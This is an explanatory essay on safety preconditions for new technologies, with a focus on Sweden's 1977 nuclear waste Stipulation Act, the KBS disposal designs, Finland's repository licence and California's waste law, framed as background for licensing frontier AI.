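# Safety preconditions imposed on new technologies: when they led to better safety engineering, when they only caused delay, and what this means for licensing frontier AI

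## What is a safety precondition, and how could one improve a technology?

A safety precondition is a requirement that must be met before anyone may build, sell or use a technology. Governments have set such requirements for nuclear reactors, medicines and many other products, and lawmakers are now considering them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most people who propose a precondition say it will make the technology safer, but some have backed one because they expected nobody to meet it.

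The best-known example of that hope is Sweden's Stipulation Act. Parliament passed it in April 1977, barring the owners of new reactors from loading fuel until they had shown how and where they could store the spent fuel with absolute safety. The anti-nuclear Centre Party, which led the government, hoped that this would stop the reactors. The owners proposed burying the waste in bedrock, a later government accepted the plan, and six more reactors started up. Swedish engineers kept revising the plan, and Finland adopted it. eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Finnish government licensed the world's first permanent repository for spent fuel. Opponents of nuclear power may therefore have helped to produce a disposal method the industry had lacked, though this depends on what would have happened without the law.

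### Preconditions and their relatives

*Safe Handling and Storage of High Level Radioactive Waste* (1979), by the reactor owners' waste project, KBS, includes the Swedish law in English. An owner needed special permission from the government and could get it in two ways. The owner could sign a contract for reprocessing, the chemical separation of reusable uranium and plutonium from spent fuel, and demonstrate "how and where an absolutely safe final storage" of the leftover waste could take place. Or the owner could demonstrate the same for spent fuel that would not be reprocessed. In both cases the owner had to provide the proof, and the cabinet judged it.

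A *moratorium* is a halt on an activity, either for a fixed time or until someone meets a stated condition. Sweden had both kinds in the 1970s. A 1973 moratorium was to last until a thorough study was complete, according to *Nuclear politics in Sweden*, an article in the magazine *Environment*. *The Government Crisis in Sweden* (Petersson, 1979) describes a one-year pause that party leaders agreed on after the Three Mile Island reactor accident in the spring of 1979, so that the country could hold a referendum. An unmet precondition has much the same effect as a moratorium while it lasts, but it also gives somebody a way to end the halt by working to meet the condition.

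A *phase-out* is a legal schedule for ending the production or use of something by set dates. In 1980, after a referendum, the Swedish parliament decided that all twelve of the country's reactors, finished and unfinished, would run and then close by 2010. According to *Opposition to nuclear power*, a history by the state-owned power company Vattenfall, parliament abolished that deadline in 1997, and two reactors closed, one in 1999 and the other in 2005. A producer can't escape a phase-out by showing that its product is safe, though it can look for a substitute.

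*Approval regulation* is a system in which nobody may market a product until a public authority has judged test evidence about it. American drug law is the standard example: since 1962 a company has had to give the Food and Drug Administration evidence from controlled studies that a new medicine works. Finland's repository for used nuclear fuel went through a similar process, although it is a facility, not a marketed product. The government could not grant the licence without a positive opinion from the radiation safety authority, STUK (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026). The waste company Posiva applied in December 2021, and STUK did not publish its assessment until August 2026. In 1977, Sweden instead left the decision to a cabinet whose members disagreed about nuclear power.

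*Technology forcing* means setting a requirement that existing methods cannot meet, so that industry has to develop new ones. The usual example is the American Clean Air Act of 1970, under which regulators set air quality standards to protect health and states had three years to meet them. In 1976 a power company, Union Electric, challenged Missouri's plan as economically and technically infeasible. The U.S. Supreme Court held that federal regulators could not reject a state plan on those grounds, and treated the three-year deadline as central to the "regulatory scheme of technology forcing". ELR's digest of the decision, *Union Elec. Co. v. EPA* (1976), notes that regulators were to set the health standards without first deciding what was affordable or possible. However, the Court also held that the Act gave companies other opportunities to plead infeasibility.

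These categories overlap. Sweden's law was a precondition, and while nobody satisfied it, it was also a moratorium on new reactors. Whether it was also technology forcing depends on how strictly one reads the word "absolutely". If the law required a store that could not conceivably fail, no method could meet it in 1977, and none could now. If it required only a store that a sympathetic minister would accept, a rough design already existed.

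### What a blocked firm might do

The hope that a precondition will improve a technology rests on the observation that firms neglect some safety research because the benefit goes to other people. Nuclear waste is an extreme case, since the people at risk from a leaking repository may live thousands of years from now and cannot refuse to buy the electricity. Swedish planning before the law fits this pattern. *Stakeholder Involvement in Swedish Nuclear Waste Management* (Elam and Sundqvist, 2007) quotes a 1971 government report, which concluded that reprocessing and storage were a future solution that "can be postponed" without endangering power production. There was little reason to do the work sooner as long as postponing it carried no penalty.

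A precondition changes the owner's financial incentives. The owner of a finished reactor that may not start loses money every month, and the fastest way to end the loss is to produce whatever the law requires. Research that previously brought no return is now needed to open the plant. In what *Swedish Nuclear Waste Efforts* (1981) calls a "crash study", the Swedish owners put some 450 scientists and technicians to work for nine months and published more than sixty technical reports.

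Sceptics start from the same loss of money but point out that research is only one way to stop it. A firm can also lobby, move its investment to another country or product, or wait if it thinks the next government will relax the rule. Or it can resort to paper compliance, which means satisfying whoever judges the requirement with documents or argument, without a matching gain in safety.

Sweden's anti-nuclear movement has long said that this happened there. Folkkampanjen's *"Solving" The High-level Waste Problem* argues that the Act pressed the industry either to work out how to handle the waste or to convince the decision makers that it had done so. It also claims that politicians from the two pro-nuclear coalition parties secretly settled the terms of a crucial 1978 decision with a member of the KBS project. Folkkampanjen was a party to the dispute, so its account of private dealings needs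 corroboration, though its point about incentives does not. A firm under a deadline will choose the cheapest demonstration that the decision makers accept. If they cannot or do not want to tell a sound demonstration from a persuasive one, the firm has no commercial reason to pay for the sound one.

Both expectations can hold. The Swedish industry could commission real geological research while lobbying ministers, and a project that began as a rushed bid for a permit could become serious engineering once the permit was secure. The useful question is which response dominates under which kind of rule.

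### Who made the demands, and why

The motives behind strict safety rules differ a good deal across the main cases, but people who cite these cases often treat either all such rules or none of them as disguised bans.

| Rule | What it demanded | Who had to meet it | What its sponsors wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law, 1962 | Evidence from controlled studies that a new drug works | Drug companies | Medicines that do what the makers claim; they did not want to stop drug-making |
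| California, 1976 | A demonstrated, federally approved way to dispose of high-level waste before the state permits new reactors | The federal government | Mixed: some wanted fewer reactors, others a milder alternative to a stricter ballot measure |
| West Germany, 1976–77 | Provision for spent fuel as a condition of reactor licences | Reactor owners, with the state responsible for the final repository | A pro-nuclear government wanted to answer critics and keep building |
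| Sweden, 1977 | Proof of how and where absolutely safe final storage could take place | Reactor owners | Centre Party: no new reactors. Its coalition partners: a compromise that left room for them |
| Switzerland, 1978 | Assurance of permanent, safe waste disposal before a licence for a new reactor | Reactor owners | Government and parliament wanted an answer to a popular initiative on nuclear installations |
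| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1987 | Scheduled cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals, later a complete end | Governments, and through them chemical producers | An end to the chemicals, though not to refrigeration |

In California, the power companies bore the consequences of the rule, but only the federal government could satisfy it, so the companies could not have lifted the ban through their own research alone. The Swiss case shows that a precondition can be the moderate option. In April 1978 the chamber considered the revision of the atomic law and the popular initiative together, according to the debate record, Swiss Parliament's *Atomgesetz. Revision* (1978). The signatories of the ozone treaty meant to end a group of products regardless of any test result, so the treaty was not a precondition. It belongs in the comparison because a producer that faces the end of its product has some of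 the same reasons to invest in a safer one as a producer that faces a precondition.

Sweden is the case where motive is hardest to determine. Before the 1976 election, the Centre Party had promised that no new reactor would start and that all nuclear power would be gone by 1985. Its leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, had sworn not to join a government that started one. But to form a government he needed the Liberals and the Conservatives, who both wanted more reactors. After more than two weeks of talks, he accepted the start of a new reactor at Barsebäck. He could not get a ban, and Elam and Sundqvist describe the new law as a way to handle the conflict inside the coalition.

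Later accounts of the Act's purpose differ roughly by allegiance. Folkkampanjen says that the Centre Party wrote it to end nuclear expansion, and adds that the motives for passing it "have been intensely debated". *Nuclear Power in Sweden*, from the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, says that parliament passed it to ensure proper waste management. Each account may be right about some of the Act's supporters. The Centre Party's partners opposed a ban and had no reason to vote for one. The concern about waste was also sincere. In 1972 a Centre member, Birgitta Hambraeus, had asked in parliament whether it was morally defensible to produce material that later generations would have to guard indefinitely. A condition was probably the only thing that people with opposite hopes could all support, since each side could expect a different outcome from the same words.

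A sponsor's motive matters here mainly because it affects how they judge whether the precondition is met. A sponsor who wants the technology gone will be reluctant to accept a good answer, while one who wants it built will be reluctant to reject a bad one. The Swedish cabinet included both kinds of sponsor.

### What would count as evidence

A rule did not necessarily improve a technology just because a better design came later. Three things would make a claim of improvement credible, but each can mislead.

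The most accessible evidence is research that starts or changes direction after the rule, and Sweden seems to offer a strong example. *Radioactive waste management*, an article from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, describes the Swedish utilities' joint fuel company as mainly concerned with reprocessing when it began in the mid-1970s. The need for more work on waste became apparent after the 1977 law. KBS itself wrote that the industry set up the project in December 1976 in response to the bill, four months before parliament passed it. Firms react to rules they expect, so research should be counted from when a rule becomes likely. Counting from enactment would have made KBS seem to predate its own cause. Even so, a burst of research shows only effort, not whether anyone is safer.

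To show that a precondition improved a technology, one needs a design that is safer in use and, ideally, a record of use with fewer leaks, poisoned patients or injuries. Medicines and cars generate such records quickly. A nuclear waste repository has to hold for many thousands of years, so it cannot generate one in time to help a regulator. The Finnish repository has not yet received its first canister. World Nuclear News reports that STUK, the Finnish regulator, must still inspect the facility before it opens, and that Posiva, the company responsible for it, has given no detailed schedule for starting. The best available substitute for a record is the judgement of a competent reviewer with time and no stake in the answer. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that STUK and its outside experts have put in more than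 250 person-years of work since 2000. That is much better evidence than the original Swedish approval. *Model or Muddle*, a critical chapter on Swedish waste policy, reports that the authorities there accepted one area of rock as free of cracks although nobody had drilled in it.

The hardest thing to establish is what would probably have happened without the precondition. In 1976, before the new law, a Swedish government commission on nuclear waste, appointed in 1972, proposed sealing reprocessing waste in canisters and placing them in tunnels a few hundred metres down in bedrock. Elam and Sundqvist call the KBS concept "quite similar" to this proposal, so the law can hardly be the source of the basic idea. It might still have influenced the date, the money or the level of detail, but each of those claims needs its own evidence, such as what the same firms were planning beforehand and what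 firms in countries without the rule did in the same years.

A full comparison also has to include the effects of whatever replaces the blocked technology. According to the World Nuclear Association, Sweden in the early 1970s relied on oil for about three quarters of its energy and a fifth of its electricity. Keeping a reactor idle while its owner studies granite for waste disposal can mean burning more oil elsewhere, and the resulting pollution should be weighed against the benefit of a better waste canister.

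### The designs that nobody finished

Another difficulty is that a demand that stops a technology outright leaves no improved design to examine. Anyone who collects examples of safer products and asks what prompted them will find many strict rules, but will miss the equally strict rules after which firms gave up. Studying a single case more carefully doesn't solve this problem. The Swedish case is famous partly because the reactors went ahead. If Fälldin had prevailed, the six reactors already running would still have needed somewhere to put their fuel, so some research would have continued. But the crash project was meant to secure a licence, and there would have been no reason to rush it.

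Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on whether restraint is possible with advanced AI, describes a related distortion. Abandoned technologies are barely remembered, and people later assume they would never have worked. The essay's examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, which were abandoned over worries about risk and cost. I doubt that another twenty years of work under a severe safety rule would have produced an acceptable aircraft, but there is no way to check.

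The losses from stopping a technology are just as hard to see. Nobody can count the patients who could have been cured by a medicine that a company dropped, and accidents that a ban prevented don't appear in the statistics either.

A partial remedy is to choose cases by the rule imposed and trace what happened in each. Nuclear waste rules suit this approach unusually well because California, West Germany, Sweden and Switzerland all tied new reactors to waste disposal within about three years of each other. However, American utilities also stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s in states without such a law, because of cost and slowing growth in demand, so a plant never built in California is weak evidence of the law's effect.

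## Did Sweden's 1977 waste law produce a safer way to bury nuclear fuel?

The Stipulation Act probably did lead to a safer way to bury nuclear fuel, but indirectly. In 1979 the Swedish government let reactors start on the basis of a burial design that nobody will build, because it was for a kind of waste that Sweden soon stopped planning to produce. Engineers in Sweden and Finland are now building a different design, which began as the same project's study of the other option in the Act. Developing it took about four more decades, most of them under a milder law. The Act deserves some credit for that design, but it also gave ministers a reason to accept thin evidence about rock, and its critics have a good case on that point.

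### Which reactors the law stopped

Thorbjörn Fälldin's opposition to nuclear power owed much to Hannes Alfvén, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had served on Sweden's first atomic energy committee and turned against the technology during the 1960s. *Identifying remaining socio-technical challenges at the national level* (Daoud and Elam, 2012) traces this influence and compares the Stipulation Act to a "trial of strength" between the pro- and anti-nuclear camps. Fälldin's Centre Party won a quarter of the vote in 1973, with the unsolved problem of nuclear waste as one of its main themes, and in 1976 he became the first non-socialist prime minister in 44 years. Folkkampanjen says that after Fälldin gave way on the Barsebäck 2 reactor, his two pro-nuclear coalition partners let the Centre Party choose the energy minister as a conciliatory gesture.

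The Act covered reactors whose owners had not applied for final approval by October 1976. It did not apply to the six reactors already running. By January 1979, according to KBS, the reactors it covered were two finished ones and four under construction.

The two finished reactors created the urgency. One was the State Power Board's Ringhals 3, on the west coast. *Radioactive Waste From Nuclear Power Plants* (Johansson and Steen, 1978) reviewed its application in September 1978. By then the reactor had its approvals under the atomic energy law of 1956 and the radiation protection law of 1958. The only decision still pending was whether its owner had met the terms of the Stipulation Act, and the reactor stood idle until the cabinet was satisfied on that point.

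The Act's phrase "how and where" called for both a method and actual rock in which to use it. How strict the law was depended largely on the word "absolutely". KBS pointed out that no human activity is absolutely safe in the strictest sense, and that the parliamentary committee that handled the bill had said it did not intend so strict a reading. Swedish lawyers give weight to such statements when they interpret a statute, so the requirement was open to negotiation before anyone tried to meet it.

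### The first design, for glass

The owners' crash project, KBS, published its first main report, KBS-1, in December 1977. It dealt with reprocessing, which the owners already planned. Their fuel company had contracts with COGEMA, a French state company, to reprocess Swedish fuel at La Hague. The plant there would dissolve the fuel, extract the uranium and plutonium, and melt the remaining high-level waste into glass. The glass would return to Sweden in steel cylinders, from 1990 at the earliest, and stay in a shallow rock store for about thirty years while its heat output fell by half.

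Workers would then seal each cylinder inside 10 centimetres of lead and 6 millimetres of titanium and lower it into a hole in the floor of a tunnel, 500 metres down in the bedrock. Only groundwater could carry the waste back up, so KBS placed several barriers between the water and the waste and assumed that the canister would eventually fail. The barriers worked as follows:

- The titanium and lead resist corrosion and keep water off the glass. The lead also absorbs radiation that would otherwise break up the water outside and release oxygen, which would corrode the canister faster.
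- The packing around the canister, nine parts quartz sand to one part bentonite, slows the water. Bentonite is a natural clay that holds on to many dissolved elements, so they move more slowly than the water does.
- The glass dissolves at about a millimetre in 3,000 years, even in flowing water.
- The rock lets little water through, and what does pass takes thousands of years to reach the surface.

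KBS assumed the canister would last only 1,000 years, though it thought the canister would probably last much longer. The people most at risk would be those drinking from a deep well near the repository. KBS calculated that, under unfavourable assumptions, they would receive at most 13 millirems a year, about a tenth of natural background radiation in Sweden. The dose would peak about 200,000 years after burial.

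Some of this work was new fieldwork. The Geological Survey of Sweden test-drilled at five sites for KBS and studied three of them closely. Researchers also worked with the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in the disused Stripa mine to examine how heat and excavation affect granite, with money from the US Department of Energy.

KBS-1 had a large gap, though. The anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen complains that the KBS-1 documents did not deal with the plutonium, because the industry did not class it as waste. That left open where the plutonium would go if Sweden never reused it.

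### The switch to copper

The same project's second report, KBS-2, published in June 1978, covered the Act's other option, burying spent fuel without reprocessing. Spent fuel still contains its uranium and plutonium, so KBS wanted a canister that would last much longer. It chose pure copper with walls 20 centimetres thick, and proposed to pack the fuel rods inside and fill the gaps with molten lead. Each canister would weigh about 20 tonnes, and thirteen reactors running for thirty years would fill about 7,000 of them.

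The copper would corrode slowly because deep groundwater contains almost no oxygen. KBS estimated that corrosion would remove a layer of about half a millimetre in a million years, and that the deepest pits would reach 60 millimetres. The Swedish Corrosion Institute was more cautious and expected the canisters to last hundreds of thousands of years, so KBS assumed in its calculations that the first ones would fail after 100,000 years.

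KBS also replaced the loose sand and clay packing with blocks of highly compacted bentonite, a clay that swells when water reaches it and closes every gap. Dissolved substances can then get through only by diffusion, which is very slow. The fuel is also a barrier, because its uranium dioxide pellets are a ceramic that would take more than a million years to dissolve.

The industry presented KBS-3, a fuller version of KBS-2, in May 1983 and has kept developing it since. Its canister now has a copper shell about 5 centimetres thick around a load-bearing cast-iron insert.

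| | KBS-1 (1977) | KBS-2 (1978) | KBS-3 (1983, in its present form) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste | Reprocessing waste in glass | Spent fuel rods | Spent fuel |
| Canister | Lead and titanium | 20 cm of copper, filled with lead | 5 cm of copper around cast iron |
| Packing | Sand with a tenth bentonite | Compacted bentonite | Compacted bentonite |
| Expected isolation | 1,000 years for the canister | 100,000 years before the first canisters fail | At least 100,000 years |
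| What became of it | Four reactors started on it; nobody will build it | No licence rested on it | The last two reactors started on it; construction has begun |

The copper design may not have been safer than the glass one, even though its canisters were expected to last longer. KBS calculated that the highest dose from buried spent fuel would be 11 millirems a year in the main case, close to the 13 for glass, although it would arrive after 70 million years. In a deliberately pessimistic case, with water reaching the surface in 400 years, the highest dose rose to about 70 millirems a year after a million years, still below the international limit of 100. The clearer gain is that direct burial accounts for all the spent fuel, including the plutonium, and does not depend on a foreign plant.

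### The rock at Sternö

The owners used KBS-1, not KBS-2, to apply for permission to load the two finished reactors. The government sent the report to reviewers in Sweden and abroad, who criticised almost every detail, according to Folkkampanjen. Their most serious objection was that no known bedrock met the conditions in the report.

In the autumn of 1978 the cabinet refused permission because the owners had not shown that a suitable body of rock large enough for the waste existed. (KBS dates the decision to 5 October, Folkkampanjen to 29 September.) The cabinet accepted the rest of the method. The Conservative leader, Gösta Bohman, cheerfully told reporters that the reactors were now 99 per cent ready to start. Centre Party members across the country attacked Fälldin for conceding so much. The coalition broke up, and a Liberal government took over.

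The missing one per cent led to a drilling programme. KBS thought its best study area was a grey gneiss on the Sternö peninsula, near Karlshamn in the south-east, where engineers had seen that little water leaked into existing rock caverns. The cabinet left the Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI) to judge the new boreholes. SKI said it lacked geological expertise, so eight geologists supervised the work. According to Folkkampanjen, seven of them concluded from the test holes that the Sternö rock was unsuitable.

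A majority of the inspectorate's board approved it anyway. Most of the board's members were politicians, one from the Centre Party and five from parties that favoured nuclear power. Folkkampanjen says the board avoided contradicting its geologists outright by approving a part of the rock where nobody had drilled. Drilling elsewhere had revealed fissures, and KBS-1 called for rock without them. In June 1979 the Liberal government declared that KBS-1 satisfied the Act.

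The count of seven out of eight comes from Folkkampanjen, a campaign with an interest in the answer. But *Model or Muddle* also reports the undrilled rock, so Folkkampanjen is not the only source for the most damaging detail.

The board defended itself by arguing that "the importance of the rock barrier must not be exaggerated" as long as the other barriers worked. This is a respectable engineering argument, because in a system with several barriers a strong canister can make up for mediocre rock. The pessimistic case in KBS-2 rested on roughly that kind of calculation. But the board was judging KBS-1, in which KBS trusted the canister for 1,000 years while the calculated dose peaked after 200,000. After the first thousand years, the glass, the packing and the rock had to hold back the waste. The Act also required owners to show where the waste could go, and they could not show that with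 a block of gneiss nobody had drilled. On the wording of the law, the critics seem to me to be right.

They also had reason to doubt that the government would judge the plans impartially. The state owned the power company applying for Ringhals 3, and Daoud and Elam note that the Swedish state has always been both the leading implementer and the leading overseer of waste management. Elam and Sundqvist describe a weak and divided government whose politicians looked for the expert whose opinion suited their policy. Folkkampanjen counts 23 foreign bodies that commented on KBS-1 and only six on KBS-2, and says the government left out many of the most forceful critics. When KBS-3 came up for review, critics asked for the missing reviewers to return, but the government excluded still more.

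Folkkampanjen says that "completely safe" had turned into "safe enough". This fairly describes what ministers did, although the committee's remark on the bill shows that the softening began in 1977, before any reactor needed it. Folkkampanjen itself accepts that the government broke no law, because the Act let the government interpret "safe".

### A referendum and a milder law

By then the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 had halted the start of new reactors again, this time until the country had voted. In the referendum of 23 March 1980 all three options promised an eventual end to nuclear power. The figures are in Folkkampanjen's *The Referendum*:

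- Line 1, with 18.9 per cent, would complete the reactors under construction, up to twelve in all, and close them as the need for electricity allowed.
- Line 2, with 39.1 per cent, added public ownership of important plants and measures to restrain electricity use.
- Line 3, with 38.7 per cent, would start no more reactors and close the six running ones within ten years.

Parliament treated the votes for lines 1 and 2 as a majority for twelve reactors. Folkkampanjen also alleges that the government had decided beforehand that a win for these two lines would settle the waste question, making KBS-1 sufficient under the Act, but it does not quote the decision. Elam and Sundqvist, who are not campaigners, describe the approval of the burial system and the start of six more reactors as parts of one settlement after the vote. Either way, the dispute over fissures in the gneiss ended with a referendum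 on a different question.

Sweden gained a burial method, but the vote also left it with much more waste to bury. Folkkampanjen estimates that line 3 would have left about a tenth as much. A rough count of reactor-years gives perhaps a fifth to a third as much, though the older reactors were also smaller.

When the Social Democrats returned to power in 1982, their energy minister refused to let the last two reactors be fuelled under the Stipulation Act, on the ground that nobody can guarantee absolute safety. In 1984 parliament replaced that law with the Act on Nuclear Activities, which required owners to handle and dispose of the waste safely but no longer "absolutely" safely. Owners also had to run a comprehensive research and development programme and submit it for review every three years. The last two reactors received permission in June 1984, on the basis of KBS-3.

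Folkkampanjen called the 1984 Act "meek" and predicted that its three-yearly review would become a formality. The new Act did drop the 1977 Act's word "absolutely", but it kept owners responsible for as long as they had waste to dispose of. Under the 1977 Act, the government lost its leverage once it granted a reactor's permit.

A separate 1981 law provided the money. Reactor owners pay a fee on every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity into a state-controlled fund, and the waste company, SKB, draws on it only for work that the authorities have reviewed. SKB began as the industry's fuel supplier and changed its name when waste became its main business.

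### What the later research added

By 1985 SKB had a ship for carrying fuel and a central store for it near Oskarshamn. Finding a burial site was much harder. In the early 1980s geologists searched the country for the best bedrock, but local people stopped them in many places. At Kynnefjäll, on the west coast, residents watched the approach roads day and night from April 1980 until February 2000, and nobody drilled there.

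In 1992 SKB stopped searching for the best rock and began looking for volunteer municipalities with rock that was good enough. It wrote to every municipality in Sweden. Two studies in the north did not lead to a site. The company then turned to places that already had nuclear plants, and two of these, Oskarshamn and Östhammar, agreed to detailed investigations. Anyone who thinks the rock should decide the site can fairly object that SKB looked for willing municipalities first. SKB eventually chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, citing the scarcity of water-bearing cracks at repository depth.

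The laboratories matter more to the question of safety. In 1995 SKB opened the Äspö Hard Rock Laboratory near Oskarshamn. Its tunnel goes down to about 450 metres, and engineers have tested full-size canisters there, with electric heaters in place of fuel. SKB opened a canister laboratory in 1998 and a bentonite laboratory in 2007. None of these laboratories existed when the government approved KBS-1. In March 2011 SKB applied to build the repository.

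The most serious scientific challenge concerned the canister's copper. Chemists had long believed that copper does not corrode significantly in pure water without oxygen, and the million-year estimates depended on this. In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reported that it does, releasing hydrogen. Hultquist, Peter Szakálos and others published further experiments from 2007 onwards. If they were right, the canister would corrode in the conditions that KBS had counted on to protect it. Researchers at Uppsala University, working for SKB, repeated the experiments with very clean copper and found no corrosion of the kind the Stockholm group reported.

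A separate worry was sulphide, which occurs in groundwater and can also be produced by bacteria. Everyone agrees that sulphide corrodes copper, but there is dispute over how much can reach the canister through the clay and whether it corrodes the surface evenly or forms pits. The copper shell is now a quarter as thick as in the 1978 design, and thinner than the deepest pits KBS predicted then, so the case for the thinner shell depends on later corrosion research.

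In January 2018 the Land and Environment Court at Nacka advised the government not to permit the repository unless SKB produced more evidence about the canister. The court listed several doubts, including corrosion in oxygen-free water, pitting by sulphide and embrittlement by hydrogen. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, which had reviewed the same plans under the nuclear law, recommended approval on the same day. SKB sent in further studies in 2019.

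The government gave permission on 27 January 2022. Lindahl, a Swedish law firm, reports that ministers considered the method the best available and its barriers safe enough even over a very long time. The permission covers 12,000 tonnes of fuel in about 6,000 copper canisters, and SKB must keep presenting its development work as construction advances.

The cabinet made the final decision, as it had in 1979, and the Stockholm chemists did not withdraw their objections. But in 2018 a court that neither the industry nor the cabinet had picked for its opinions could formally state its doubts, and SKB had to answer them with experiments before ministers decided. The geologists at Sternö had no such formal role in 1979.

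SKB broke ground at Forsmark in January 2025, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026). The research obligation remains, and in June 2026 the government approved the continuation of the national research programme (Regeringskansliet, *Regeringen godkänner fortsatt program för slutförvar*, 2026).

### What Sweden would probably have done anyway

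The basic plan predated the Act, since KBS-1 built heavily on the outline from the government's 1976 waste inquiry, the Aka Committee. The committee included members from all five parties in parliament and was unanimous.

The Aka Committee's *Spent nuclear fuel and radioactive waste* (1976), the English summary of its report, also proposed that the power companies pay for everything through a special fund, and estimated that half an öre per kilowatt-hour would be enough. The committee wanted detailed geological studies to start early, primarily near Forsmark and Simpevarp, the site of the Oskarshamn reactors. SKB was choosing between these two places thirty years later. So neither the idea of the fund nor the eventual location can be credited to the Act.

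The committee's main recommendation, however, was to plan a Swedish reprocessing plant that could treat 800 tonnes of fuel a year, employ almost a thousand people and open by the early 1990s, at an estimated cost of 4,000 million kronor. It thought engineers could develop a way to bury spent fuel directly and wanted further studies, but it considered wasting the remaining uranium and plutonium a decisive disadvantage. Daoud and Elam conclude that technical research at the time gave priority to fuel supply and that the Stipulation Act reversed that priority.

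The strongest evidence that the Act changed something is the reactor owners' work on direct burial. The Act named direct burial as a way to qualify, which gave them a commercial reason to work out in detail an option that the official inquiry had just ranked second. They did so within fourteen months of the law passing. No reactor was started on the basis of KBS-2, but KBS-3 was developed from it.

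Other pressures also pushed Sweden toward direct burial. The joint European reprocessing project at Mol in Belgium, on which Sweden had relied, ended in 1974. In the late 1970s President Carter curtailed reprocessing in the United States, and Daoud and Elam say that direct burial then became the only politically and technically safe choice for Sweden. Swedish plans for a reprocessing plant were also losing support as the public turned against nuclear power. Without the Act, Sweden would probably still have chosen direct burial. I suspect it would have done so some years later, with less detailed work behind the decision and with the state, rather than the reactor owners, doing more of the research.

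The 1977 law had less effect on the quality of the final design than on its timing. The work at Äspö, the canister tests and the argument over copper made KBS-3 credible. The owners did this work under the 1984 Act and paid for it through the fee. Parliament might never have passed the 1984 Act without the scandal over the 1977 law. It's also possible that the Aka proposals would have become law quietly in the late 1970s if the Centre Party had lost the election. The laws that California, West Germany and Switzerland passed in the same years offer some check on these guesses.

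Finland is a limited comparison because it used the Swedish disposal method. Its government set the industry a timetable in 1983, with target dates for choosing a site and starting disposal, and Finland is now ahead of Sweden without ever having kept finished reactors from starting up over waste. This shows that a timetable can get a design built, but it leaves open who would have developed the design if Sweden had not.

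### Whether anyone has buried fuel yet

Nobody has buried spent nuclear fuel this way yet. The Finnish repository, Onkalo, lies more than 400 metres down in 1.9-billion-year-old rock beside the Olkiluoto reactors. In late August 2026, three weeks after the regulator, STUK, gave its favourable assessment, workers began drilling the first hole that will hold an actual canister, according to World Nuclear News' *Drilling of deposition holes starts at Onkalo* (2026). The operating licence followed on 22 October.

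The licence allows Posiva to bury up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in fuel. World Nuclear News reports that this is about 3,300 canisters, that no more than 60 will be buried each year, and that the work would last into the 2120s. Posiva must give STUK an updated case for the repository's long-term safety within ten years.

A full rehearsal in the encapsulation plant, from August 2024 to January 2025, showed that the facility needed improvements before it could operate, according to Tu.no's *Snart klar* (2026). STUK has yet to carry out its final inspection. Joule Post reported on 30 November 2026 that disposal should begin in the first half of 2027, but Posiva has not confirmed that date.

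## What did similar waste laws do in California, Germany and Switzerland?

Three other governments tied new reactors to waste disposal at about the same time as Sweden, with very different results. California's law blocked new reactors and led to almost no research, because only the federal government could meet the condition and federal officials lost nothing by leaving it unmet. West Germany let reactors start based on contracts and plans, and the country later abandoned the one repository site those plans relied on. Switzerland's results were closest to Sweden's. Its rule led the reactor owners to drill deep, and after the government rejected half of their first submission, they went on to find better rock.

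### A condition the applicants could not meet

California's law was a milder substitute for Proposition 15, a June 1976 ballot initiative that would have barred new reactors until someone developed a permanent way to dispose of the waste. The initiative would have left California to judge whether the method was safe. The legislature passed its version as amendments to a 1974 act that requires a utility to get a certificate from the state's Energy Commission before it builds a power plant. The amendments were to take effect only if the initiative failed, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), which upheld them. Voters rejected the initiative, so the amendments took effect.

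The main section, *Cal. Public Resources Code § 25524.2*, forbids the commission to certify a reactor until it finds that a federal agency has approved "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". It does not require a working repository, so it is milder than the Swedish condition, which also required showing where the waste would go. Either house of the legislature can reject the commission's finding by majority vote within 100 legislative days. If the commission repeats the finding, both houses can still overturn it by statute.

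The section exempts four reactors that were already under way, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre. All four started up between 1983 and 1986, according to the California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020). The law therefore blocked only planned reactors, and no Californian utility had a finished one standing idle, as the Swedish State Power Board had at Ringhals.

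San Diego Gas & Electric had a fairly advanced plan for a plant called Sundesert near the Arizona border. The commission had to report by law early in 1978 whether it could make the required finding, so that the legislature could consider an exemption. On 25 January the commission reported that it could not. The legislature granted no exemption, and the company dropped Sundesert.

Three other utilities asked the commission to reconsider, and it refused in March. In *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition*, Ryan (1978) forwarded the order to the heads of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In the order, the commission described its January decision as advisory and open to revision. It also promised to follow federal work on waste standards and repository design, and to press in federal proceedings for a programme that would settle the matter.

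The California Energy Commission's *Status of nuclear fuel reprocessing, spent fuel storage, and high-level waste disposal*, drafted by one of its committees, had already made recommendations for federal programmes, but the full commission did not adopt the draft in its January decision. The commission acted on the promise in December 1981, when it joined other states in a submission to an NRC proceeding on how much confidence regulators could have in future waste disposal (State Group, 1981). But these were only comments on other people's work, whereas the Swedish owners had run their own research project. A Californian utility could also have paid for research, but it could not have built a permanent repository or applied for a licence for one, because Congress had made the federal Department of Energy responsible for them.

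### Upheld because it was not about safety

Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 left nuclear matters to the federal government. The trial court agreed but the appeals court did not, and on 20 April 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the waste condition.

The majority held that only the federal government may regulate reactor safety, while the states decide whether they need a power plant, what kind it should be and what it may cost. A state ban based on fear of radiation would therefore have been invalid. California maintained that its concern was money, because without a disposal method, spent fuel would fill the storage pools, reactors might have to shut down, and nobody could estimate what their electricity would cost.

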